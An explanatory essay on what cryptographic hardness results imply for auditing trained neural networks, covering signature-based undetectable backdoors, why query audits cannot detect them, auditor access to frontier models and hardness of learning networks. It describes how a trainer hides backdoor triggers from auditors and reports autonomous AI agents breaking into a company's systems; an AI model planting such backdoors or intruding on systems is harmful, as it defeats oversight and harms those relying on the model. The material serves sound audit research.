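# What cryptographic hardness results imply for verifying trained neural networks

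## What an auditor is asked to certify, and what cryptographic hardness means

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets by repeatedly adjusting them on example data. In all but the smallest networks, nobody can tell from the weights what the network will do on every input. Training takes money, hardware and expertise, so many organisations buy a trained model or hire someone to train one, and must then decide whether to trust it. Since 2022, theoretical computer scientists have studied how much an auditor can determine by examining the model. Some of their results show that, for certain kinds of model and tampering, any fast procedure that could tell a tampered model from an untampered one would also solve problems that cryptographers and complexity theorists have long believed no fast procedure can solve.

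*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that began this work, gives the usual illustration. A bank hires a company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that decides whether to approve a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank can easily test accuracy by holding back some past applications whose right answers it knows and counting the classifier's mistakes. But a test on a thousand such applications has about a 99.9% chance of missing a fault that affects one application in a million.

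Suppose Snoogle has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret (the backdoor key) change the model's output on inputs of their choice. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers how to alter the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank's classifier approves the loan. Someone who would have been refused 20,000 asks for 20,013.47 and gets it. The altered application is a trigger. Ordinary customers almost never submit one by accident, so the bank's held-back applications will not contain one.

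What the bank can check depends on its access to the model. With black-box access, it can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, it can see the model's full description, including every weight. A white-box auditor can also run the model on any input, so a backdoor hidden from that auditor is also hidden from a black-box auditor, but one hidden from a black-box auditor may still be detectable with white-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the two terms describe the auditor's powers here, whereas much of the earlier literature used them for the attacker's.

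### Weights, process, answers

"Certify the model" can mean several things, and the hardness results bear on them very unequally.

The bank might want a certificate that the function computed by the finished weights is accurate, treats two groups of customers alike, has no backdoor, or has no adversarial examples (inputs altered so that the model gets them wrong). Such a claim does not concern how the weights were produced. In their MIT course slides, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) ask that checking such a property require few resources, which rules out retraining the model and favours methods that need less or lower-quality data than the trainer had.

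A certificate about the process is a claim that these weights came from a specified training procedure, run on specified data with specified random numbers. The random numbers matter because training normally starts from random weights. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the cheating trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the randomness. Even a perfect certificate of process doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate, robust, fair or aligned, as noted in the course slides.

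Other certificates concern a single answer, and people confuse two claims about it. The first is that the answer is what a stated program gives on a stated input. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes cryptographic certificates for this claim, meant for cases where an organisation claims to run one program and customers suspect it of running another. The second claim is that the answer is correct. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan give the example of a patient who receives a diagnosis from a model that scores 99% on its benchmarks and wants to know whether that particular diagnosis is correct. Proving this requires a definition of "correct" that a checking algorithm can apply, and the definition will differ from one field to the next.

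A proof that the approved model issued a particular loan approval would not help the bank, because a backdoored model passes that check every time. A proof that the approval was right would help, but no algorithm defines the right loan decision. A certificate of process would catch Snoogle, provided it covered the random numbers. The bank would most naturally ask for a certificate that the weights it has contain no backdoor, and this is the certificate that the cryptographic obstacles affect.

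### The vocabulary of hardness

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's effort by how it grows with the input length *n*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2^*n*, the number of strings to try in a search of all *n*-bit strings, is about 10^30. "Efficient" in this literature means polynomial time, usually with random choices allowed. Quasi-polynomial time grows like *n* raised to the power log *n*, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than 2^*n*.

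A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*, as 2^−*n* does. The definition is useful because an attacker who makes a polynomial number of attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still has a negligible chance overall.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Given *f*(*x*) for a random *x*, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input that *f* maps to the same value. One candidate in the MIT course raises a number *g* to the power *x* and keeps the remainder on division by a large prime; recovering *x* from the remainder is the discrete logarithm problem. Much of cryptography, including digital signatures, requires only that some one-way function exists. In a signature scheme, the signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with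 the public key, but without the secret key nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

A commitment is a short string that fixes data or weights without revealing them. If Snoogle handed over a commitment to its weights today, it could not later open it to a different set of weights. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Together, these would let Snoogle show that the committed weights produced the refusal of Mrs Jones's application while keeping the weights secret. Soundness protects the bank by ensuring that it has only a small probability of accepting a false claim. Allen and colleagues warn that in the blockchain world "zero-knowledge" often just means that a proof is short and quick to check, whether or not it hides anything.

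A hard problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, will come up repeatedly. It asks an attacker to recover a secret list of numbers from noisy linear equations. Suppose the secret is (3, 5) and we work with remainders modulo 17. The sum 4·3 + 7·5 is 47, which leaves 13, but the attacker sees the coefficients 4 and 7 and the value 14, which is off by one. Another equation has coefficients 2 and 11 and shows 9 where the true value is 10. If the values were exact, the attacker could quickly find the secret by eliminating unknowns, as in school algebra. With noisy values, each elimination step combines errors, and with a few hundred unknowns the total error soon becomes too large to recover the secret this way. The best known algorithms, including quantum ones, take time exponential in the number of unknowns. In the decision version, the attacker only has to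 tell such equations from ones with purely random right-hand sides, which seems to be no easier.

Nearly every result in this field has a proof by reduction. To show that a new problem is hard, one assumes a fast algorithm for it and uses that algorithm to build a fast algorithm for an old problem. For example, the optimisation paper *0/1 integer programming over polytopes of Chvátal rank one* (2026) gives a fast way to turn a batch of equations into a logical formula. If the equations came from LWE, some assignment makes the formula true; if they were random, then with high probability none does. A single call to a solver for these formulas, even one that beats guessing by only a modest margin, therefore separates the two cases and breaks decision-LWE. The theorems on backdoors use the same kind of argument with a backdoor detector in place of the solver, so an auditor who built such a detector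 could also use it to break codes.

### Alike to every test, or only to fast ones

Suppose a generator stretches a random 20-bit seed into a 40-bit string. There are about a million seeds and about a trillion 40-bit strings, so the generator can produce at most about one string in a million. An examiner runs the generator on every seed, lists the outputs, and accepts a string only if it is on the list. This test accepts every generated string and at most about one truly random string in a million. Its advantage, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is about 0.999999.

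Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any test, however slow, can have, so here it is at least 0.999999, where the maximum is 1. With a 256-bit seed and a 512-bit output, the distance is even closer to 1, but the examiner's list would need 2^256 entries, which no computer will ever be able to compile. If no faster test has more than a negligible advantage, the generated and random strings are computationally indistinguishable, even though their distributions hardly overlap.

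A small total variation distance is a much stronger guarantee of similarity than computational indistinguishability. If honest and tampered training produce models whose distributions are at distance 0.01, an auditor with unlimited computing time gains an advantage of at most 0.01 from examining the model. This bound requires no assumption about hard problems. The distance also limits how much ordinary accuracy the tampered model can lose. In an example from *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the honest model tells cats from dogs with 99% accuracy, so at distance 0.01 the tampered one is at least 98% accurate. In this literature, a backdoor is undetectable if the backdoored model is computationally or statistically indistinguishable from an honestly trained one at a stated level of access.

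### Why the results are conditional

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would show that P differs from NP, which remains an open problem. So any theorem that rules out only fast detectors depends on an unproven assumption, as in "if LWE is hard, no efficient test finds this backdoor." Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe this as win-win, since either the construction is secure or someone learns to solve a famous problem.

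The assumption behind a hardness result can turn out to be false. In the autumn of 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This 1999 hypothesis said that the time needed to solve 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three terms can be made true, grows exponentially in the number of variables *n*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 to the power *O*(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*), where the exponent grows just slightly more slowly than *n*. Hundreds of published lower bounds, perhaps thousands, had assumed the hypothesis. Their proofs still show that the bounds follow from the hypothesis, but since the hypothesis is false, they no longer establish the bounds themselves. Brunner and colleagues recover many of the bounds, with a small loss in the exponent,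 from a weaker 1990 hypothesis that the new algorithms do not contradict. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) records that a conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, was also refuted.

The theorems about backdoors do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). They require only that certain problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, which is a much weaker assumption than that they take exponential time. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* shows that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do more. A claim about how running time grows can therefore be refuted without any practical effect, and it can also hold while problems of a particular size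 are easy. A theorem that no polynomial-time test exists does not establish how many hours an auditor would need to examine a given network.

How much faith a hardness assumption deserves also depends on whether it concerns the worst case or random instances. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances. Cryptography uses random keys, and a trainer can plant a backdoor using random numbers, so both require nearly all random instances to be hard. LWE owes much of its reputation to a theorem of Regev's that connects the two kinds of hardness. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and finding the shortest vector joining any two of its points, even approximately, appears to be very hard. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating such short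 vectors in every lattice. Random LWE is therefore hard if quantum computers cannot efficiently solve this approximation problem for some lattices.

People disagree about how much assurance such a reduction gives at the sizes used in practice. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputes a defence of one lattice standard that relied on one, and the defender had conceded that the reduction was asymptotic.

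### How the assumptions stand in late 2026

The weakest assumption, and so the safest, is that one-way functions exist. It is enough for the black-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which use digital signatures. Events in December bear on this assumption. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December three US agencies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though without an immediate and widespread threat. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the systems. The companies said that the post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, are not affected, according to Alspach (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI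 Confirm Cryptography Risk*. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the labs are also withholding their methods.

So outsiders cannot tell which candidates for one-way functions are now in doubt, and relying on any particular textbook example would be rash. But the assumption is only that some one-way function exists, which is true if LWE is hard. Bogdanov and colleagues had written earlier in the year that neural networks had compromised no standardised cryptographic primitive and that nobody expected them to. Later events have undermined that statement, though the part of cryptography their own theorem uses seems to be intact.

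In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped develop. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered the key of a small challenge version in under four hours on a 96-core server. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. The attack does not carry over to LWE, because HAWK's security depends on a different lattice problem, module lattice isomorphism, as Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains.

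Anthropic's November results came closer. They include a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. The algorithm exploits the extra algebraic structure of module lattices, which the current standards also use because that structure makes encryption faster. A group of cryptographers reviewed the work in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found the attack far from practical, because even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard parameters. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speed-up appears only when a parameter called the degree becomes extremely large, and the standards fix it at 256, 512 or 1,024.

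The white-box backdoors discussed so far rely on assumptions about unstructured rather than structured lattices. They hide their secrets in normally distributed random numbers with no algebraic structure, and their security proofs rest on the hardness of general lattice problems. Anthropic reported no improved classical or quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG judges that other findings in the same collection strengthen the theoretical foundations of unstructured lattice cryptography. This is good evidence for the assumptions, but how much a strong system's failed search shows depends on the effort that went into it. CIRG asks the labs to publish what they tried and for how long.

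A second quantum paper, *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), addresses a problem that in suitable forms is equivalent to plain LWE. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found its main result in July. The algorithm does not yet give an attack on LWE, because it needs a quasi-polynomial number of quantum samples and the known reduction from LWE supplies only a polynomial number. Someone may close that gap, so this is probably the most important line of work published in 2026 for anyone who relies on the white-box theorems to follow.

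Planted clique, the assumption behind another of Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions, has weaker support. If each pair in a population of a million people is acquainted or not on the toss of a coin, the largest group in which everybody knows everybody will have roughly 40 members. If someone then secretly picks 200 people and introduces them all to one another, an exhaustive search can find the group, but the known polynomial-time methods start to work only when the group has around 1,000 members, the square root of the population. The assumption is that no efficient method does substantially better. It concerns random instances, and no theorem like Regev's ties it to a worst case. No deployed encryption standard depends on it either, so fewer people have a reason to attack it. The published AI results described above do not change its support, which consists of decades of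 failed attempts and proofs that particular families of algorithm cannot succeed.

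## Testing by queries

The bank can use its held-back applications to estimate reliably how often Snoogle's classifier errs on similar ones. If the bank draws 10,000 past applications at random and the classifier gets 9,700 right, its accuracy on the population they came from is very probably within half a percentage point of 97%. The margin depends on the number of tests, not on the size of the network or the honesty of the trainer. However, the bank must choose the applications itself and keep them from Snoogle, and the estimate applies to future applicants only if they resemble past ones.

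Queries also work for differences between averages, such as the gap between a model's approval rates for two groups. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes, then trained a second network to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. When the second network was reasonably large, extra queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. They suggest this is because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain everything the auditor needs.

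### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs in the test distribution. A single random test misses the failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To have a 95% chance of detecting the failure at least once, an auditor must reduce the probability of missing it to 0.05. This requires *pn* to be about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20), or about 3/*p* tests.

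For a failure that affects one application in a million, the rule gives three million tests. A computer can run them quickly, but the bank would also need to know the right answer for each application. For a failure with frequency 2^−128, the rule gives 3 × 2^128 tests, or about 10^39. At a billion tests a second, they would take more than two trillion times the age of the universe.

By the same rule, an auditor who sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For a thousand tests, that bound is 0.3%. The bound applies only to the bank's own test distribution. Snoogle's paying customers submit altered applications from outside that distribution, and the failure rate on those is 100%.

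A planted fault could plausibly have a frequency of 2^−128. As a warm-up to their main theorem, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor that activates only when certain features of the input match a secret pattern of *n* random bits. The trainer chooses *n*, and any particular input matches with probability 2^−*n*.

### Why a cleverer search does no better

Auditors can vary inputs systematically, follow up on odd answers and concentrate on regions where the output looks unstable. This often works better than random testing for finding accidental faults, because similar inputs tend to fail together and the model's confidence may drift before its answer changes.

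With a secret pattern, the auditor gets exactly the answers the honest model would give until a query happens to match. Those answers carry no information about the pattern, so choosing each query based on earlier answers works no better than fixing all the queries in advance. If the pattern is 128 bits long, the chance that any of *q* queries matches is at most *q* × 2^−128. This bound doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve, and it holds even for an auditor with unlimited computing time, provided the number of queries is limited.

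The pattern backdoor has two other weaknesses. Anyone who reads the model's description can find the pattern and use it, and anyone who sees enough triggers can work it out. Goldwasser and colleagues deal with both by replacing the pattern with a digital signature. To state what this achieves, they first define a backdoor precisely.

### The definition

The definition involves three algorithms that run in time polynomial in a security parameter *n*. In the theorem below, *n* can be thought of as the length of a signature in bits.

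- **Train** is the honest procedure. It takes examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier *h*, which answers +1 or −1 to every input.
- **Backdoor** is the cheating procedure. It takes examples from the same distribution and returns a classifier *h̃* together with a backdoor key.
- **Activate** takes an input *x* and the backdoor key and returns an altered input *x′*, the trigger, which lies within a fixed distance γ of *x* and reverses the answer: *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*).

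Nothing so far requires secrecy. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every data distribution and every polynomial-time auditor *A* who can only query the model, the difference

|Pr[*A* accepts *h*] − Pr[*A* accepts *h̃*]|

is negligible in *n*. The comparison is always with a particular honest procedure, so the definition has no content until someone has said what honest training would have been. Like a small total variation distance, undetectability limits how much accuracy the tampered model can lose, because measuring accuracy on fresh examples is itself an efficient query test. A good score is therefore no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

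### The signature theorem

The 2022 theorem states that if one-way functions exist, then every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable. The backdoored model contains the ordinary classifier, unchanged, and a procedure for checking signatures. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the model returns the answer specified in the message; otherwise, it returns the ordinary classifier's answer. The check uses only the public key, which is stored in the model. Snoogle, the malicious trainer, keeps the secret signing key, which serves as the backdoor key.

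Because the ordinary classifier stays intact, its type doesn't matter. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* notes that the method works for classifiers of text, images or numerical data.

The proof shows how to use a successful auditor to forge signatures. Suppose an auditor's queries distinguish the backdoored model from the honest one with advantage ε. The two models agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so an auditor who never submits a validly signed input gets the same answers from both and reaches the same verdict. The auditor must therefore submit a validly signed input with probability at least ε.

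A forger who has somebody's public key but no secret key can train an ordinary classifier, add the check with that public key, and let the auditor query the result. The forger runs the check on each query and keeps the first one that passes, which contains a valid signature on a message the key's owner never signed. The forger therefore succeeds with probability at least ε, in little more time than the audit took. If the signature scheme is secure, every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of success, so ε is negligible too.

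This reduction loses very little, so it is more informative about practical sizes than many asymptotic results. Designers of signature schemes commonly aim for forgery to take about 2^128 steps. If a scheme meets that target, even the best possible query audit takes about as many steps, which is not far from the 10^39 tests the purely random auditor needs.

The theorem requires inputs that can hold a signature, which takes hundreds of bits. The loan example is misleading here because it involves so few possible inputs. Only 10,000 amounts lie between 20,000.00 and 20,099.99, so if Snoogle's trigger were always one of these, the bank could resubmit a single refused application with every amount in the range and see which one the classifier approved. An image or a long document can hold a signature in small changes that nobody notices, but a short form with a few tightly constrained fields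 may not, and it could be worth testing every small alteration to such a form.

### Triggers that teach nothing

Suppose the bank catches a thousand of Snoogle's customers and obtains the original and altered versions of each application. With the signature backdoor, an investigator still could not learn to make new triggers from these examples. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

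The definition of a non-replicable backdoor compares two investigators. Both have the backdoored model, but only Alice can request triggers for inputs of her choice. Each tries to produce a pair of inputs that are close together but receive opposite answers. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient Alice, there is an efficient Bob whose probability of success is within a negligible amount of hers. The definition is comparative because most classifiers have adversarial examples that nobody planted, and Bob may find some of those unaided. It also forbids Alice from reusing a trigger she received, because she could otherwise succeed just by pairing it with a nearby input that gets the normal answer.

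The proof has Bob simulate Alice's situation. He generates a fresh pair of keys, replaces Snoogle's public key in the model with his own, and runs Alice's method on the modified model, using his secret key to supply every trigger she requests. If Alice ends with an input that carries a new valid signature, she has forged that signature, which happens with negligible probability. Otherwise, the opposite answers on her pair of inputs come from the ordinary classifier, so the pair works equally well on the original model and Bob can submit it as his own.

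Non-replicability mainly protects Snoogle's business, since a customer who has bought one trigger cannot make another for a friend. The bank is more likely to find a trigger by investigating suspicious approvals than by running tests. A captured trigger is useful evidence that something is wrong with the model, but the bank cannot use it to find the others. However, the same paper also describes backdoors hidden from white-box auditors, and for these, a single trigger and the original input it was made from are enough to make more.

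### What a reader of the weights could find

The undetectability guarantee applies only to auditors who test the model by querying it. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model's internals, and in the simplest version the check is a separate piece of code attached to the network. Michael Kim, one of the paper's four authors, gave Quanta Magazine the hypothetical example of a line of Python that reads "If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different." An auditor who found such a line could reject the model or delete the check.

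Even an auditor who can inspect the whole model could not find an input on which the backdoored and ordinary models differ. The reduction uses such an auditor to forge signatures. The forger can give the auditor the whole model instead of answering queries, because the model contains the public key and nothing secret, and any differing input the auditor found would still include a forged signature. So the auditor could report that a loan classifier contains a signature check with no evident use, but could not produce an application that the check would cause it to approve. The white-box results address whether a trainer can also conceal the check, or plant a backdoor that doesn't need one.

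### What this means for audits that rest on queries

An auditor with only query access can certify averages and bound how often the model fails on a stated distribution, but cannot certify that the model has no backdoor with any feasible number of queries. The auditor also cannot expect to get around this limit by reconstructing the model from its answers, because learning a model from queries is itself a hard problem. Query tests may still find carelessly made backdoors, but an auditor who finds none cannot tell a clean model from a carefully tampered one.

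The reduction does not depend on the model's answer being a single bit. If a tampered model reproduces the honest one's entire output on every unsigned input, an auditor gains nothing by also seeing the probabilities behind each answer or the written reasoning that precedes it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an intermediate "grey-box" level of access that includes both output probabilities and the activity of neurons inside the network. The theorem still holds when an auditor sees output probabilities, but seeing the neurons' activity might expose the backdoor's signature check. The same level includes permission to train the model further, which might disable a backdoor even if the auditor never finds it.

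Goyal and colleagues observed a similar divide in a simpler setting. They simulated a developer who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input, and trained detectors on 1,500 small classifiers to notice the substitution. Detectors that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, regardless of detector size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each answer helped, as did access to the network's internal layers. The experiment is only an analogy, because this kind of cheating involves no backdoor or cryptography, but it shows that seeing more outputs doesn't help an auditor when those outputs contain no evidence of tampering.

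Many outside auditors have had little more than query access. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that developers of the most capable models often restrict external evaluators to black-box access and give them days rather than weeks. Two evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. The main exception is models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to inspect, such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, which *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists as partially open.

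Auditors have sometimes had less than black-box access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

In the autumn of 2026, developers began to widen access by placing outside evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that these organisations have much narrower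 access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised, mainly because of limits on talking to staff and reading internal messages.

For finding a backdoor, access to the network's internals matters more than access to staff messages, and the four arrangements differ in how much they give. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, will analyse model internals. METR's terms let it read records of the training run and sample from versions of a model saved during training, though sampling is still a form of querying. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and with selected internal evaluations. None of these assessors has set out to look for a backdoor planted by the developer. If an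 auditor relied on queries alone, sent a thousand a second nonstop for six weeks, could reliably mark every answer, and saw no failures, the sample-size rule would let them rule out only failure rates above about one in a billion.

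## Reconstructing a model from its answers

An auditor who can only query a model might try to copy it. With enough questions and answers, the bank could train a model or work out a set of written rules that agrees with Snoogle's classifier, then examine the copy. Whether any fast procedure can do this is a question in learning theory. Cryptographers have been interested in it since the 1980s because a function that nobody can learn from examples can be used to hide information.

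### What counts as learning

The standard definition is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. It starts from a class of functions, such as all networks of a given size and number of layers. One function in the class, the target, labels inputs drawn from some distribution, and the learning algorithm receives only the labelled examples. An algorithm PAC-learns the class if, for every target, every input distribution and every choice of ε and δ, with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a predictor with error at most ε. It is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and 1/δ. When the target outputs a number, the error is usually the average squared difference between prediction and target.

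In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) also define two easier tasks. A distribution-specific learner has to succeed on only one known input distribution, and a weak learner only has to beat guessing by a small margin. A theorem that rules out even these learners is stronger than one that rules out only full PAC learning.

A PAC learner's copy may disagree with the original on up to an ε fraction of inputs, which limits what the bank can learn from it. Snoogle's signature backdoor changes the answer on a negligible fraction of ordinary applications, so the honest classifier is an excellent copy of the backdoored one by the PAC standard. Even a perfect PAC learner could therefore return a model without the backdoor, and the bank would learn nothing about the tampering.

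The definition also does not specify the copy's form. A proper learner must return a member of the class, while an improper learner may return any predictor that runs efficiently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses logical rules to illustrate how large the difference can be. Suppose the bank's rule approves anyone who meets every condition on at least one of three lists. No efficient algorithm can always find a good rule of this form from examples unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think very unlikely.

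But the same rule can be written as a long series of checks. Each check takes one condition from each of the three lists and requires the applicant to meet at least one of them. An applicant who satisfies a whole list passes every check, and an applicant who fails some condition on each list fails the check made of those three conditions. An improper learner can therefore start with every possible three-condition check and remove any that an approved applicant fails. It never removes a genuine check, and with 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant it starts with at most eight million checks. Given enough examples, the remaining checks predict well, but there may be far too many for an auditor who wants a readable rule.

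The hardness theorems below all concern improper learning. They rule out every efficient predictor, readable or not.

### Functions that hide a key

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant found the basic argument. In public-key encryption anyone can encrypt, so an attacker can encrypt random messages and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and message as they like. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption function, so a learner that predicted the labels of new ciphertexts could decrypt secret messages. Therefore, if a class of functions includes the decryption functions of a secure scheme, no efficient algorithm can learn that class, even weakly. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) describes this as a common way to prove hardness. Kearns and Valiant applied the argument to finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and whose only memory is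 their current state, drawn from a fixed set. Daniely and Vardi report that learning automata was shown to be at least as hard as breaking the RSA cryptosystem or factoring certain large integers.

Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov extended the argument to neural networks in 2006. A halfspace is a single linear test, such as "income minus twice the debts exceeds 30,000", and an intersection of halfspaces accepts an input only if it passes several such tests. A small network can compute one, with a hidden neuron for each test and an output neuron that switches on only when all the hidden neurons do. Klivans and Sherstov showed that decryption in a lattice cryptosystem like Regev's is an intersection of this kind. But Zhao points out that the hard inputs are encrypted random messages, which nobody uses to audit a model. The theorem leaves open whether networks are learnable on more natural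 inputs.

Later work therefore used Gaussian inputs, with each coordinate drawn independently from the normal distribution, and networks of ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant, or zero if that is negative. Daniely and Vardi proved hardness for three hidden layers, counting every layer that applies a ReLU. They assume the existence of local pseudorandom generators, which stretch a random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can reliably tell from a random one, even though each bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. Daniely and Vardi use the bits of a string as labels. If the string came from the generator, a small network fits the labels, so a learner can predict the ones held back, which is impossible if the string is truly random. An efficient learner could therefore tell the two kinds of string apart and break the generator.

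Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, reduced the three layers to two. They assume that learning with rounding (LWR), a close relative of LWE, is hard. LWR disguises each value by rounding it instead of adding a random error. If the remainders modulo 17 in the earlier LWE example are rounded into four bands, the attacker learns only that the first value, 13, lies between 11 and 14, and that the second, 10, lies between 7 and 10. Rounding always gives the same input the same label, so a fixed network can compute the labels exactly. It could not reproduce LWE labels, because they contain random errors.

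The evidence that LWR is hard is somewhat weaker than the evidence for LWE. The known proofs that LWR is as hard as LWE apply only when the number of samples is limited relative to the modulus, but a learner may use any polynomial number. Chen and colleagues also assume that LWR resists algorithms that take slightly longer than polynomial time.

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) extended this line of results to networks with one hidden layer. It considers labels that follow a rapid wave along a secret direction in space, with a little Gaussian noise added. The labels look unrelated to the inputs to anyone who does not know the direction. One layer of ReLU neurons can compute a zigzag wave exactly over as long an interval as the proof requires. A learner that predicted slightly better than the constant average would reveal that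 a secret direction existed, which would give a fast quantum algorithm for a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The paper leaves open the case where the noise is exponentially small or absent.

The bank can choose its queries instead of relying on random examples. This helps when the network has one hidden layer. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm that learns any such ReLU network from queries in polynomial time. They prove that choosing queries does not help enough for deeper networks. The table gives the terms of each theorem. A "noticeable" margin is one that shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some polynomial.

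| Theorem | Functions | Inputs | Assumption | What no efficient learner can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Finite automata | Worst case | RSA is secure, or factoring is hard | A noticeable edge over guessing |
| Klivans and Sherstov | Intersections of *n*^*c* halfspaces, for any constant *c* > 0 | Worst case | Short lattice vectors are hard to approximate | A noticeable edge over guessing |
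| Daniely and Vardi | ReLU networks, three hidden layers | Gaussian | Local pseudorandom generators exist | Arbitrarily small squared error |
| Chen and colleagues, random examples | ReLU networks, two hidden layers, no noise | Gaussian | LWR is hard | Squared error of 1/poly(*d*), for *d* input coordinates |
| Chen and colleagues, chosen queries | ReLU networks, six hidden layers, or some larger constant | Gaussian | Decisional Diffie–Hellman for six; LWE for the constant | Squared error of 1/16 |
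| Li and colleagues | ReLU networks, one hidden layer, small Gaussian noise | Gaussian | Short lattice vectors are hard to approximate, even for quantum computers | A noticeable edge over a constant guess |

### One reduction in full

The theorem about chosen queries matters most to an auditor, and its proof is short. It uses a pseudorandom function, which is a family of functions, one for each secret key *s*. Anyone with the key can compute *f*_*s* quickly. An efficient examiner without the key, who may query the function anywhere, cannot distinguish it from a function whose answers were each decided by a coin toss. Chen and colleagues use a pseudorandom function that maps *d* bits to one bit and can be computed by a small ReLU network. Their argument runs as follows, with numbers chosen for convenience.

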